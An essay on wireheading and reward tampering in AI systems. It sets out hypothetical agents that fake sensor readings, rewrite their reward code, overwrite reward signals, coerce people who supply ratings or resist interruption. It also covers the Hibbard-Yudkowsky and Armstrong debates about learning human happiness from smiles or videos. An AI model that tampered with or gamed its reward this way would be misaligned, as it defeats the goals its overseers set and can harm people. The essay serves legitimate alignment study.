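# Wireheading and the problem of specifying a genuine reward or human happiness

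## What wireheading is, and how a reward differs from what it measures

Wireheading is a failure in which an artificial intelligence (AI) system takes control of how its goal is measured and raises the measurement, instead of achieving the goal. It arises because people can rarely give a machine a goal directly, so they use a score, a rating or a set of labelled examples to stand for what they want. For a sufficiently capable system, changing the score may be easier than achieving the goal.

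The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments in the 1950s in which James Olds and Peter Milner let rats stimulate their own brains through an electrode. The noun "wirehead" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction. In his novella *Death by Ecstasy* (1969), wireheads are addicts with a current running into the pleasure centre of the brain.

People engage in milder forms of wireheading. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014), includes counterfeiting among them. Money is supposed to measure the value of goods and services, and a counterfeiter prints money without providing either. A student who breaks into the school's computer to change a grade does much the same, as does a firm that pays for favourable reviews of its product.

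### From the world to the reward

The problem is plainest in reinforcement learning. A program, called the agent, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Training then adjusts the program so that it more often takes actions followed by high rewards. The reward is only a number, and the method doesn't require the machine to enjoy it. For example, the designers of a self-driving taxi want passengers to reach the address they asked for, so they give the taxi one point whenever its GPS receiver shows the right position at the end of a ride, and nothing otherwise. Over many thousands of rides, the taxi learns to drive to the address.

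Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a division of labour. One half of the work is to build an agent that is good at collecting reward, and the other is to build a process that supplies suitable rewards. The standard mathematics takes the second half for granted: it assumes that the designers have assigned rewards in such a way that collecting the most reward amounts to completing the task. Everitt and colleagues question that assumption and separate the intended reward, which encourages the task, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. A reinforcement learning agent chooses its actions so as to make the expected value of

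R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ

as large as possible, where each R is the observed reward at one step. The intended reward appears nowhere in the sum.

The reward signal is the number the agent receives. The intended goal is what the designers want, whether or not they have written it down. A measurement channel connects the two. It is the chain of sensors, people, wires and programs that turns the state of the world into a number, and an agent can in principle take control of it at any link.

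Everitt and colleagues imagine a taxi whose reward depends on readings from its receiver. The taxi discovers a bug in the receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination, and it stops driving. A sensor can also give a false reading without being damaged, as when a picture is placed in front of a camera. In formal models of such cases, "delusion" means any change to an agent's sensors or inputs that makes the observed reward differ from the true one.

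The next component is the reward program, the code that compares the reported position with the address and returns a one or a zero. An agent able to rewrite this code could make it return a one every time. Some versions of the game Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, so a capable game-playing agent might set its own score. Something similar happened in Eurisko, a program that Douglas Lenat developed in the late 1970s to make discoveries by revising its own rules of thumb. Eurisko rated each rule by how often it had contributed to a good result. According to Yampolskiy, a rule emerged that only searched for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of their proposers, which earned it a very high rating. To remedy this, Lenat separated the scoring code from the code that Eurisko could modify.

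People are part of the channel too, because a good reward program is hard to write from scratch and designers often train one on human judgments, such as passengers' ratings. The taxi could then pressure the passengers or forge the ratings. Everitt and colleagues describe a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and writes its own update, which replaces the reward program with a version that always returns the maximum. The last link in the channel is the reward signal itself, a value on a wire or in memory, and the most direct way to capture the reward is to overwrite that value.

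All of these are tampering, because the agent changes the process that produces the reward. Exploiting a flaw in that process while leaving it intact is not tampering. For example, if the taxi learns to leave its passengers at the right coordinates but on the wrong side of a motorway fence, it earns its point without altering the receiver, the program or the ratings.

One way to avoid the channel is to give the agent a utility function, a rule that assigns each state of the world a number for how good it is. For the taxi, the function would assign one to every state in which the passenger is at the requested address and zero to the rest. An agent that maximises this function gains nothing from fooling the receiver, because doing so doesn't change where it believes the passenger is. Everitt and Hutter (2016) point out two drawbacks in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*.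 Somebody has to write the function, which is difficult when the goal is as vague as making humans happy. The function also has to work on the agent's internal picture of the world, which the designers may be unable to read in a neural network. Rewards avoid both problems, since a user can hand them out in proportion to satisfaction. An obvious compromise is to let the agent infer the utility function from the rewards.

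### Why the signal is a good explanation of itself

A machine that works out a goal from rewards is weighing hypotheses, which in this setting are guesses at what the rewards are for. Each hypothesis has a prior, the probability the learner gives it before seeing any data. Each also has a fit to the data, meaning how probable it made the observations that then came in. Bayes' rule combines them:

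probability after the data ∝ prior × probability of the data under the hypothesis.

Suppose the taxi's learner considers two hypotheses, that the reward is for delivering passengers and that it is for a receiver's report of delivery. As long as the receiver is accurate, both predict the same rewards, so the rides provide little or no evidence for one over the other. Then the receiver reports arrival a street too early, and the learner gets the point anyway. The receiver hypothesis predicted this. Under the passenger hypothesis, it would take a faulty instrument, which might have had a probability of one in a hundred. That single ride shifts the odds a hundredfold, so a learner that favoured the passenger hypothesis by 100 to 1 now considers the two equally likely.

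The receiver hypothesis is a degenerate explanation in which the goal is the signal itself, or the recorded examples, rather than what they stood for. If the goal is defined as the output of the channel's last link, the hypothesis always fits the data, because the data are that output. Every error in the channel is therefore evidence against the intended goal but not against the signal.

More data of the same kind will not show an agent what its reward depends on, and the observation that would show this is dangerous. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) discusses an agent that may hold a model of the world in which its reward equals whatever number is entered at a certain keyboard. The agent may also give meaningful weight to a more benign model, in which taking over the keyboard would earn little reward because it would not satisfy the operators. If the agent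 simply weighs the two models by probability, it has a reason to seize the keyboard to find out which one is correct.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists knew well before AI researchers did that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once people optimise it. This is the current version of a claim the British economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody uses it for control.

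*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how this happens in the training of today's AI models. Let r\* be the true objective, which nobody can observe, and r̃ the proxy reward that developers compute from human ratings, automatic checks or another AI's judgments. The proxy is faulty wherever it ranks outputs differently from r\*. Early in training this matters little, because outputs with a high r̃ tend to be good. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs of a kind that the evaluator rarely saw in its own training, where superficial marks of quality determine the score. This requires no bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the proxy.

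David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into four variants. In the regressional variant, selecting on a noisy measure rewards luck as well as merit. In the extremal variant, a relationship between the measure and the goal that held in ordinary cases fails in extreme ones. In the causal variant, an intervention changes the measure but not the goal, because the measure never caused the goal. In the adversarial variant, other parties exploit the measure for their own purposes. A captured sensor seems closest to the causal variant, since the agent changes the reading without advancing the goal.

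Stuart Armstrong, a researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019) that every case of wireheading therefore falls under Goodhart's law, because the agent is maximising a proxy instead of the intended goal. But not every Goodhart failure is wireheading. A school that teaches to the test optimises a proxy, and its pupils may end up with a narrower education than the test was meant to certify. Still, the school gets its results by drilling skills and facts, which teachers do anyway, and the test still measures what the pupils write. A student who alters grades in the school's computer is tampering with the measurement itself. Armstrong treats a result from the boat-racing game CoastRunners similarly. The agent learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the course. This is certainly a Goodhart failure, but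 hitting targets was part of the game and the score counted them correctly. Armstrong thinks it is probably not wireheading, since the agent did not take over a narrow measurement channel.

One commenter on Armstrong's essay asked why the distinction matters, since the solution seemed to be the same in both cases, a reward that matches the real goal. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) offers a good answer, which is that the two problems need different solutions. Today's typical reward hacking, where the reward process works as built but measures the wrong thing, requires a better specification of the task. Wireheading requires an architecture that keeps the agent from controlling its reward signal, because even a perfect specification doesn't help if the agent can change what gets reported.

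### Two problems with one name

Writers on AI use "wireheading" for two problems. In one, a system takes control of its own reward. In the other, people tell a system to make them happy, and it stimulates their brains or drugs them instead of improving their lives. AISafety.info, an introductory website, describes both and uses heroin as its example of the second.

A system that takes control of its own reward might be harmless if it then stopped doing anything, but a powerful one might instead act to prevent anyone from interrupting it. Proponents of shard theory, among others, doubt that this will happen. They hold that training gives a system a collection of drives tied to particular contexts, rather than a desire for reward itself.

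Anyone can see that the taxi has failed, whatever their theory of the good life, because it has not moved. The drugged population is harder to judge because the pleasure is real. Most people would say that such a life leaves out much of what makes life worth living, but according to AISafety.info, some pure hedonists hold that only pleasure and pain matter. The Alignment Forum's *Wireheading* entry takes a side on what people value when it calls this pleasure "counterfeit utility".

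The two problems can also coincide. If a system earns reward for human contentment, the human brain is one of its sensors, and the system can take control of the reward signal by stimulating the brain. Yampolskiy describes machines that would make humanity perfectly happy with the universe as it is and collect the reward without doing any difficult work. In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues warned of a cruder version, in which an agent with a human in its reward loop has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) quotes the warning and adds that when an agent changes what its user prefers, the wireheading happens in the user, not the machine.

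### Excluding a goal by its form

If recognising a counterfeit always required a full account of the genuine article, then excluding wireheading would be as hard as specifying human values, and nothing would be gained by treating it separately. Hence the interest in a syntactic definition, one that refers only to the form of an agent's beliefs, model or causal structure and not to what people value. Companies use rules of this type. An employer can forbid staff to approve their own expenses without any opinion on which expenses are worthwhile, and the rule stops a whole class of fraud. (It does not stop two colleagues from approving each other's.)

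If wireheading could be defined by the form of a goal, a designer could have a machine generate every goal that fits its training data and then remove those with that form. This would eliminate the wrong goals that fit the data best before the designer had to address the question of values. Everitt and Hutter attempt something similar by restricting an agent's actions with a condition on its beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as wireheading.

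Any such definition may be incomplete because, as *Defining AI wireheading* points out, wireheading is "in the eye of the beholder". If people really do want nothing but a high score, an agent that takes control of the scoreboard is doing its job. Whether the act is a failure or a success depends on the intended goal, so a definition that ignores values cannot distinguish the two. Armstrong is nonetheless hopeful. In a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he said that a captured measurement is a small and simple part of the universe, whereas the real goal concerns a much larger part. He thought a formula might express that contrast without saying what the goal is, and put the odds that a sufficiently clear formula exists at 40%.

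Proposals to train a machine on smiles, videos or users' approval all raise the questions of why the wrong explanation of the data fits so well and whether anyone can rule it out by its form alone.

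## Machines trained to make people smile

In *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001), a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison proposed building machines with an unconditional love of all humans. He offered this as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard preferred to shape what a machine wanted because laws are always ambiguous, and he worried that a super-intelligent machine would search them for loopholes as a lawyer would.

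Engineers first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then fix the finished recogniser inside a much more powerful machine, where it supplies a positive reward when people are happy and a negative one when they are unhappy. The powerful machine also learns to predict future happiness, health and wealth, and these predictions form part of its reward.

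Hibbard saw some of the dangers himself. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, because that would raise the average. His model was a mother who values each of her children and attends most to the one in need.

### Tiny smiles

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what was then the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the proposal would be fatal. In a 2003 exchange with Hibbard on a mailing list, he objected that either a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine. In a 2006 draft of a book chapter, he asked whether the machine would cover the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. He gave his fullest account of the problem in a 2008 essay, *Magical Categories*.

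Suppose the engineers train the recogniser on three smiles, labelled positive, and on some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. The machine later becomes very powerful and encounters a molecular smiley face. A rule that counts this face as a smile and a rule that doesn't can both sort the training pictures perfectly, so nothing in those pictures favours the rule the engineers had in mind.

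This would be a minor mistake in a program that organises photographs. Here, the machine searches for whatever earns the most reward, which may be unlike anything in the training pictures. A molecular face could score as high as a living person, or higher if it comes closer to the pattern that the recogniser learned. It also needs almost no material, so a machine that can build at that scale would get far more reward from a tonne of tiny faces than from looking after people with the same total weight.

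### Why more pictures do not help

The obvious remedy is a larger training set. *Magical Categories* explains why this is not enough by counting the possibilities. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible images, a number nearly 20,000 digits long. A concept such as "smile" says yes or no to each of them, which makes 2ᴺ possible concepts. Every labelled picture eliminates half of the concepts that remain, so after n different pictures the number that still fit is

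2ᴺ⁻ⁿ.

A million pictures barely reduce the number of possible concepts. For any image the learner hasn't seen, exactly half of the remaining concepts classify it as a smile. A learner that weighted these concepts equally would therefore give even odds that the next image shows a smile, however many images it had already studied.

Real learners do generalise, because every learning method favours some concepts over others. Computer scientists call this preference the method's inductive bias, and it acts as a prior. Suppose one hypothesis is that the positive label means a happy person, and another is that it means a smile-shaped pattern. Both predict every label on photographs of smiling people, frowning people, cats and boats, so a thousand more such photographs would leave the odds between them unchanged. The same is true of the taxi's rides with an accurate receiver.

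In practice the extra photographs may do harm, because some of the people in them felt miserable but smiled for the camera. If the engineers label these pictures "happy", each one supports the pattern hypothesis, as the receiver's error did in the taxi.

Holding back some pictures as a test does not reveal the problem either. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that may not be true and that he could not trace to a source. US Army researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it then sorted another 100 correctly. But it did no better than chance on the Pentagon's own photographs. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test pictures had the same flaw as the training pictures because they came from the same batch.

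A picture helps only if the hypotheses disagree about it, as they would about a smiling mannequin labeled "not happy". Engineers can add pictures of mannequins, statues and cartoons, and each will eliminate some wrong concepts. But they have to think of a case before they can label it, and a machine more capable than they are could make things they never thought of.

### Why "happy" looks like a simple category

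Almost everyone can see that a molecular smiley face is not a happy person. Yudkowsky thinks this ease leads people to underestimate the complexity of concepts they have shaped to serve their values. The boundaries of such a concept depend on many values at once, and sometimes on moral reasoning that people do only when a new case comes up. For example, pictures of living and dead people in ancient Greece would not teach a machine whether it is murder to switch off the life support of someone with severe brain damage, because life support did not exist then and the question could not have affected how anyone labelled the pictures. The right answer can also depend on the purpose. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, even though she is paint and not a living person.

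The other mistake is what he calls anthropomorphic optimism. People search for plans using their own preferences, so a plan they would hate seems stupid to them. They assume an intelligent machine would reject it too, even though the plan is stupid only by their own standard.

One of the essay's examples is out of date. Yudkowsky ridicules the idea of getting good chess from a neural network by showing it winning and losing sequences of moves. In 2017 DeepMind did something close to that with AlphaZero, training a network on the results of games it played against itself, although AlphaZero also searched ahead through possible moves. A network can evidently learn more from examples than he expected in 2008. But the rules of chess determine who won every game, including games unlike any that a human has played, whereas nothing comparable determines whether a life is happy.

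### Would a capable machine make so gross an error?

In his first message in a June 2006 email debate, Hibbard replied that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will be able to build a system that recognizes human expressions more accurately than any human and isn't fooled by pictures of smiley faces. He was sharper in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he accused Yudkowsky of making contradictory assumptions by imagining a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

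In his second answer, Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell them apart, since any program can do that by comparing pixels. His concern was how the machine would classify each of them, which depends on information that isn't in the images. In his first answer, he had already objected that people talk as if the machine will look over its code and reject it when it does the wrong thing. The machine *is* the code, so it has no separate point of view from which to do this.

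Hibbard gave his best response in his third message. He argued that people agree about most classifications, which is how they understand one another, and that they don't really dispute whether a molecular smiley face is human. A sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as people do if it were rewarded for agreeing with them. His claim about what machines can learn has held up well. Today's language models can easily explain why a smiley face is not a happy person.

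A powerful machine's understanding of what its engineers meant does not solve the problem with the 2001 design, because the design does not reward that understanding. The reward comes from a recogniser that engineers trained earlier and then froze. The machine could know exactly what they meant and still collect reward for satisfying the recogniser they built, just as a tax adviser can know what a legislature intended and still use a loophole. Hibbard's objection to Asimov's laws therefore also applies to his own recogniser.

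In the 2003 exchange, Hibbard had made a different argument, based on child development. A baby loves its mother because of simple things such as warmth, milk and smiles. As the child learns about the world, it connects these to a rich set of values about her as a person. Hibbard expected any truly intelligent machine to do the same, and to associate happiness with family, freedom, friends and meaningful work. He wrote that he delighted in the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but that it never occurred to him to drug her or replace her with a doll and a tape recording.

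The example shows that at least one kind of learner can start from crude signals and end up caring about what those signals indicate. But evolution built a great deal into humans, and Hibbard does not explain which parts of it produce this result. Without that explanation, there is no reason to expect a machine with a different inductive bias to develop the same way.

### Would people keep correcting it?

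Hibbard had already changed the design by the time of the debate. In *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, a 2004 symposium paper, he proposed that the machine should keep learning to recognise happiness. One set of processes learns to recognise humans and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree with its judgments. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded when the first set detects happiness. He also wanted the machine to weight the long term heavily, so that it would not trade people's later happiness for immediate pleasure. In his second message to Yudkowsky, he repudiated the hard-wired version.

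Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two designs, mainly because of timing. While the machine is weak, it can't make molecular faces, so nobody has reason to correct it about them. Once it can make them, a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs a few programmers' frowns. The new reward for agreement has the same weakness as the old reward for happiness, since the machine could mass-produce tiny speakers that say "Yes! Good job!"

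The 2004 design is also circular, because the people whose agreement trains the recogniser are those it currently counts as human. If it ever counts something that isn't human, that thing will help determine what it counts as human next. Hibbard introduced continual correction to deal with gradual changes in how people live and express themselves, and it would do that. But it protects against a large error only if the correction arrives before the machine can manufacture approval.

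Hibbard asked for a fairer test and listed six conditions that a critic should grant. The machine recognises people and their emotions as well as any human, and keeps relearning how to do so. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing the unhappy. It combines people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change their number. It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness. It has a model of what produces long-term happiness in each person, and another of how people affect one another. Yudkowsky dismissed the list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. That was too quick, since the conditions about death and population size rule out terrible ways to raise the score. But they do not settle what the machine may do to a living person to make the recogniser register happiness.

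### How well a face shows happiness

A smile is a poor sign of happiness because people can smile without being happy and be happy without smiling. Someone can also produce smiles deliberately without producing any happiness. Better recognition reduces the first problem but not the second, because the recogniser may correctly detect a smile that was produced this way.

Psychologists disagree about how serious the first error is. Basic emotion theory holds that humans share a small set of evolved emotions, including happiness, anger and fear, each with its own facial expression. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues challenged this view. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues, 2026) cites the objection that facial configurations do not match emotion categories reliably enough for an observer to infer one from the other. Other researchers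 think the usual six or seven categories are too few.

*EmoNet-Face* (Schuhmann, Kaczmarczyk et al., 2025) tested finer distinctions. Four psychology experts rated each of 2,500 portraits for 40 emotions, on a scale from 0 (absent) to 7. Agreement between pairs of experts averaged only 0.20 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On one face, two experts rated "relief" 0 and another rated it 7. The experts agreed most about elation and amusement, so a smile detector would be working with some of the clearest expressions.

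Schuhmann and colleagues concluded that general-purpose AI models were on average little better than guessing at this task, whereas a model trained specially for it matched the experts. Hallmen and colleagues showed that the first result depended heavily on how the models were questioned. One of the instructions required a model to name exactly 25 emotions per face, so a model that detected three had to add 22 others. Hallmen and colleagues instead asked eleven fairly small open models one yes-or-no question per emotion and used the probability that each model assigned to "yes". On the five emotions that experts agree about most, the agreement between two experts was 0.468. The average agreement between a model and an individual expert was 0.553, and all eleven models matched an expert's ratings better than a second expert did. Only one model clearly did better than the combined judgment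 of three experts.

Hibbard's prediction that machines would read expressions as well as people do has therefore come true, at least for still portraits. But these ratings record what observers see in a face, and an AI image generator made all the portraits, so none of them shows a person who actually felt elated. Hallmen and colleagues also ran a test that uses photographs of 171 people posing expressions, and it counts the posed expression as the correct answer. A machine can do very well on both tests without any evidence about what anyone felt.

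In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on observers' ratings of podcast clips and tested them on people who had rated their own feelings. Their measure of agreement is 1 when two sets of ratings match perfectly and about 0 when they are unrelated. In a set of 273 monologues, a voice model scored 0.48 at predicting how excited observers thought the speakers were, but 0.03 at predicting how excited the speakers said they were. A text model scored 0.64 at predicting how positive observers thought the speakers felt, and about 0.31 at predicting how positive the speakers said they felt.

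The human observers did no better. Their ratings of positivity agreed with the speakers' own at 0.30 to 0.35, and their ratings of excitement did not agree at all. A model that learns from observers will tend to repeat their mistakes, however much data it has. Results were much better on the monologues that a language model judged most personally significant, where the same model predicted positivity at 0.8, although the researchers checked only a tenth of the significance judgments by hand.

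Unhappiness may not show in the face. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving* (2025), software read 15 of 24 participants' faces as neutral throughout the most critical test, in which a pedestrian crossed in front of an automated car. Sometimes a human expert misses the feeling. *End-to-End Facial Expression Detection in Long Videos* (2025) describes four moments in a recording when a person reported happiness and the model detected it, but the expert had labelled the expression "others". Four moments are only anecdotal evidence, but they suggest that the software's reading of a face is not necessarily the least reliable step in measuring happiness.

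### If the sign were perfect

Suppose engineers built a recogniser that accepted every genuine human smile and nothing else. *Magical Categories* argues that the machine would appear to work only while it was weak, when pleasing people was its only way to get smiles. Once it was strong enough, it would wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. This is wireheading in the full sense, because the human face is part of the measurement channel and the machine has taken control of it. The molecular faces, by contrast, exploit a flaw in the recogniser but leave it intact.

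The difficulty remains even if the machine measures something deeper than a smile. By 2008 Hibbard had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", a standard that a drugged or wired population might well fail to meet. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he acknowledged that this was still a mistake, because the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He still considered the smiley-face argument wrong, and now also moot. His concession is more damaging than the argument he rejected, because the problem he conceded arises even if the machine recognizes satisfaction perfectly and people really are satisfied.

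Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), abandons the idea of recognising happiness from its outward signs. He also doubts that people can write down what they value. He cites experiments in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs and researchers secretly handed them the other one. Many readily explained why they had preferred it. He suggests that machines should learn values statistically, as translation programs learned languages from examples after rules written by linguists worked poorly.

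The design again has two stages, but the first machine only builds and reports a detailed model of the world and the people in it. A second machine uses the model to decide what to do. For each possible future, it has a simulated version of each person rate their experience between 0 and 1. To address the error of 2012, Hibbard has the second machine judge outcomes at one time from the perspective of people at a different time. If it uses the perspective of people as they were before it changed them, it gains no reward by making them easier to please. The same rule could hold the machine to values that people later outgrow for good reasons, and Hibbard treats how it should adapt to an evolving humanity as a further problem.

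## An AI trained on videos of happy people

Hibbard came to think that machines should learn human values statistically, from examples. Stuart Armstrong has a thought experiment about the simplest way to do this. Engineers show a system videos of happy people, each with a high score, and may add some videos of sad people with low scores. Nobody defines happiness for the system, so it has to work out what the scores measure, and it eventually becomes powerful enough to act on its answer.

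At least two answers fit the training. The engineers may want people to be happy, which Armstrong calls R1, or they may want videos of happy people, which he calls R2. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA* (2022), a public question-and-answer session about his Oxford startup, Armstrong granted that R2 is more compatible with the training. A system that acted on R2 alone might fill the universe with recordings and have no reason to keep anyone alive.

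R2 is a degenerate explanation. The system could recognise happy people without error, know that a recording isn't alive, and still conclude that the engineers were asking for recordings. Philosophers and computer scientists call the general difficulty symbol grounding. It is the problem of how a sign, such as a word or a score, comes to stand for one thing and not another.

### Why the videos fit better than the people

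Armstrong told Daniel Filan, in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, that the wireheaded interpretation is always the best explanation of the training data because it fits the data perfectly. It fits because, as with the taxi's receiver, the score depends on what people show, even when they feel something else.

A constructed example gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that scorers mark 1,000 videos as happy. In 980 of them the people really were happy, and the other 20 show actors who felt wretched that day but smiled convincingly. Take R2 to mean that a video earns its mark by what is visible on the screen. R2 then gives every one of the 1,000 marks a probability of one. R1 has to treat the 20 actors as scoring mistakes, so it needs an error rate, and the rate that suits it best is 2%. The probability of all the marks under R1 is then

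0.98⁹⁸⁰ × 0.02²⁰ ≈ 2⁻¹⁴¹.

Each halving of the likelihood is one bit, so R1 loses about 141 bits. The 20 actors account for about 113 of them. The rest come from the 980 correct marks, each of which had a probability of only 98% under R1.

To end up as probable as R2, R1 would need a prior 2¹⁴¹ (more than 10⁴²) times as high. Many learning methods favour simple hypotheses, and the standard way to do this is to halve a hypothesis's prior for each extra bit in its description. R1's description would therefore have to be 141 bits shorter than R2's. That is only about 18 characters of ordinary computer text, so a modest difference in simplicity could make up the loss. But the loss grows with the amount of data, while the difference in simplicity stays the same. With 100,000 videos and the same proportion of actors, R1 would be more than 14,000 bits behind.

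Careful engineers might find the 20 actors and remove them. R1 would then no longer need an error rate. Both hypotheses would give the remaining 980 marks a probability of one, so the choice between them would depend on the prior. R1 cannot do better on data of this kind, because no hypothesis can give the data a probability higher than one.

The engineers could instead keep the actors, ask them how they had felt, and mark their videos as sad. R2 would be wrong about 20 videos and R1 about none, so the 141 bits would count in R1's favour. But the mark would then depend on both the video and the actor's answer, and a new degenerate explanation, that the engineers want videos accompanied by reports of happiness, would fit perfectly. The measurement channel would be longer and probably better, but the system could still mistake the channel's output for the goal.

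Armstrong's "always" needs qualifying, because a tired scorer might mark a weeping man as happy, and R2 would then be wrong about that video too. The only hypothesis certain to fit every mark, including the mistaken ones, is that the goal is the mark itself.

### The next-best explanation

Armstrong is nonetheless fairly hopeful about R1. A system with a good model of the world already represents people, their happiness and sadness, and the reactions and hormones that go with these states, so R1 is not very complicated for it to consider. In the interview with Filan, he ranked R1 below the wireheaded reading but far above explanations that have nothing to do with people, such as stock prices or the movements of Jupiter's moons. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

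The constructed example supports the comparison with stock prices. Suppose the system considers the hypothesis that a video's mark depends on whether a certain share rose on the day of filming. If the share's movement is unrelated to the marks, the system can do no better than even odds on each video, and the hypothesis loses 1,000 bits, while R1 loses 141.

If Armstrong is right that R1 comes second, engineers could exclude the wireheaded reading and take the next candidate. They could then define people and happiness by pointing at examples, without the long definitions that no one has yet managed to write. Armstrong does not expect that pointing vaguely at good outcomes would be enough. Engineers would probably have to add more training data, which would never be perfect.

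R1 easily beats the stock-price hypothesis, but the dangerous alternatives are much closer to R1. A third hypothesis is that the engineers want people who look happy. It concerns living people, so a rule against goals about recordings would not exclude it. It also gets all 1,000 marks right, including those of the 20 actors, which puts it 141 bits ahead of R1. A powerful system that acted on it could fix people's faces into permanent smiles, as Yudkowsky feared with the perfect smile recogniser. The example therefore supports Armstrong's claim that R1 is much easier to find than an unrelated explanation, but it does not put R1 in second place.

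R1 is also less definite than it looks. Armstrong's research concerns concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept learned from examples to situations where features that used to occur together no longer do. Energy is an easy case from physics, because the relativistic concept is not quite the same as the earlier one but is clearly its successor. Temperature has at least two successors: a quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of being hot or cold. Happiness seems closer to temperature. In a video of a wedding, the couple's pleasure and their satisfaction with their lives probably occur together, but a drug could give them the pleasure without the satisfaction, and the video doesn't show which one the engineers meant.

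Armstrong doesn't believe that human values have a true essence waiting to be found. He concludes that no theory guarantees success or failure. His favourite example of success is the phrase "all men are created equal". The people who wrote it did not intend to give women the vote, yet he thinks their words led fairly directly to the suffragettes.

### Exponentially many rivals

On the forum where Armstrong published the argument, a reader objected that it might work in a tiny model of the world with two hypotheses, but that a realistic model has exponentially many, so the probability of the happy-humans hypothesis would be exponentially small. Another reader replied that this hypothesis also has exponentially many versions, and that the relevant figure is their combined probability, which includes every goal that would make people happy if a system achieved it.

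The first reader answered that this holds only if the extra dimensions are irrelevant. Suppose a system describes the world with yes-or-no features, and a hypothesis about the goal specifies a value for each. Adding ten irrelevant features, such as whether people wear hats, multiplies both the total number of hypotheses and the number of good ones by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so the proportion of good ones stays the same. Adding ten features that must each take one particular value for life to go well, such as whether people are conscious and whether they are free to leave, also multiplies the total by 1,024. But the number of good hypotheses doesn't grow, so their share falls to 1/1,024 of what it was. The reader added that even irrelevant features do some harm, because they spread the same training data over a larger space, and more hypotheses still fit the data.

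As with the count of concepts in *Magical Categories*, counting hypotheses is not enough to show which one a system will learn, because every working learner favours some over others. If a system's model of the world already contains people with minds, it may take very little extra information to specify "conscious and free to leave", since the people in its training videos are nearly always both. Both readers were arguing about how much weight a realistic prior gives to goals that would be good for people, and nobody in the exchange had a way to calculate that weight.

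### Happiness as a hidden cause

Another reply was to change the prior deliberately. Designers would build the system to treat a smile as evidence that something good has happened, rather than as good in itself. This requires a generative model, which describes how causes produce observations. Here the causes are people's hidden mental states, and the observations are their expressions. The system uses Bayes' rule to infer the state from the expression, and assigns value to the state.

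For example, suppose that half of all people are happy, that happy people smile 80% of the time, and that unhappy people smile 10% of the time. A smiling person is then 89% likely to be happy. On a film set, where unhappy actors might smile 70% of the time, that probability is only 53%. If the system has itself wired someone's face into a smile, the person will smile whether happy or not, so the probability returns to 50%. A system of this type gains nothing by manufacturing smiles, because it takes their cause into account.

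The approach also handles the 20 actors. The system can combine the goal of happy people with an account of the scorers, who judge by what they see. This combination predicts every mark, so R1 no longer loses 141 bits. R1 instead needs bits to describe how the scorers work, but a system with a good model of people may already have that description.

But the combination fits the data only as well as R2 does, so something else has to make the system value the hidden state. The reader who made the proposal suggested giving priority to hypotheses in which other agents' mental states predict the scores. R2 involves only video files and a player, so this priority would count against it. That may be sensible, but the designers would then be ruling out R2 by choosing the right kind of goal themselves, rather than relying on the videos to do it. A critic in a related discussion expected training to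 favor the wrong concept. On this view, a system trained to predict its labels will model the people who supply them, including their mistakes, and learn the concept of things that look happy to humans. A hidden-state model also doesn't rule out a drug that produces the state itself.

### Pursuing both goals

Armstrong's fallback for a system that cannot tell which goal the engineers meant is to have it pursue both. In the question-and-answer session, he said that this would be safer than pursuing only the one that fits the training better. The system may still fill much of the universe with videos, but it will also act to make people happy.

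For this to work, each goal needs diminishing returns, so that the system gains less from each further unit of success. People's own preferences usually have this property. Armstrong points out that many people have never settled how many human lives the *Mona Lisa* is worth, but most possible answers lead to a world with both art and living humans. He suggested to Filan that a simple way to combine goals in this spirit is to take the logarithm of each and add them up.

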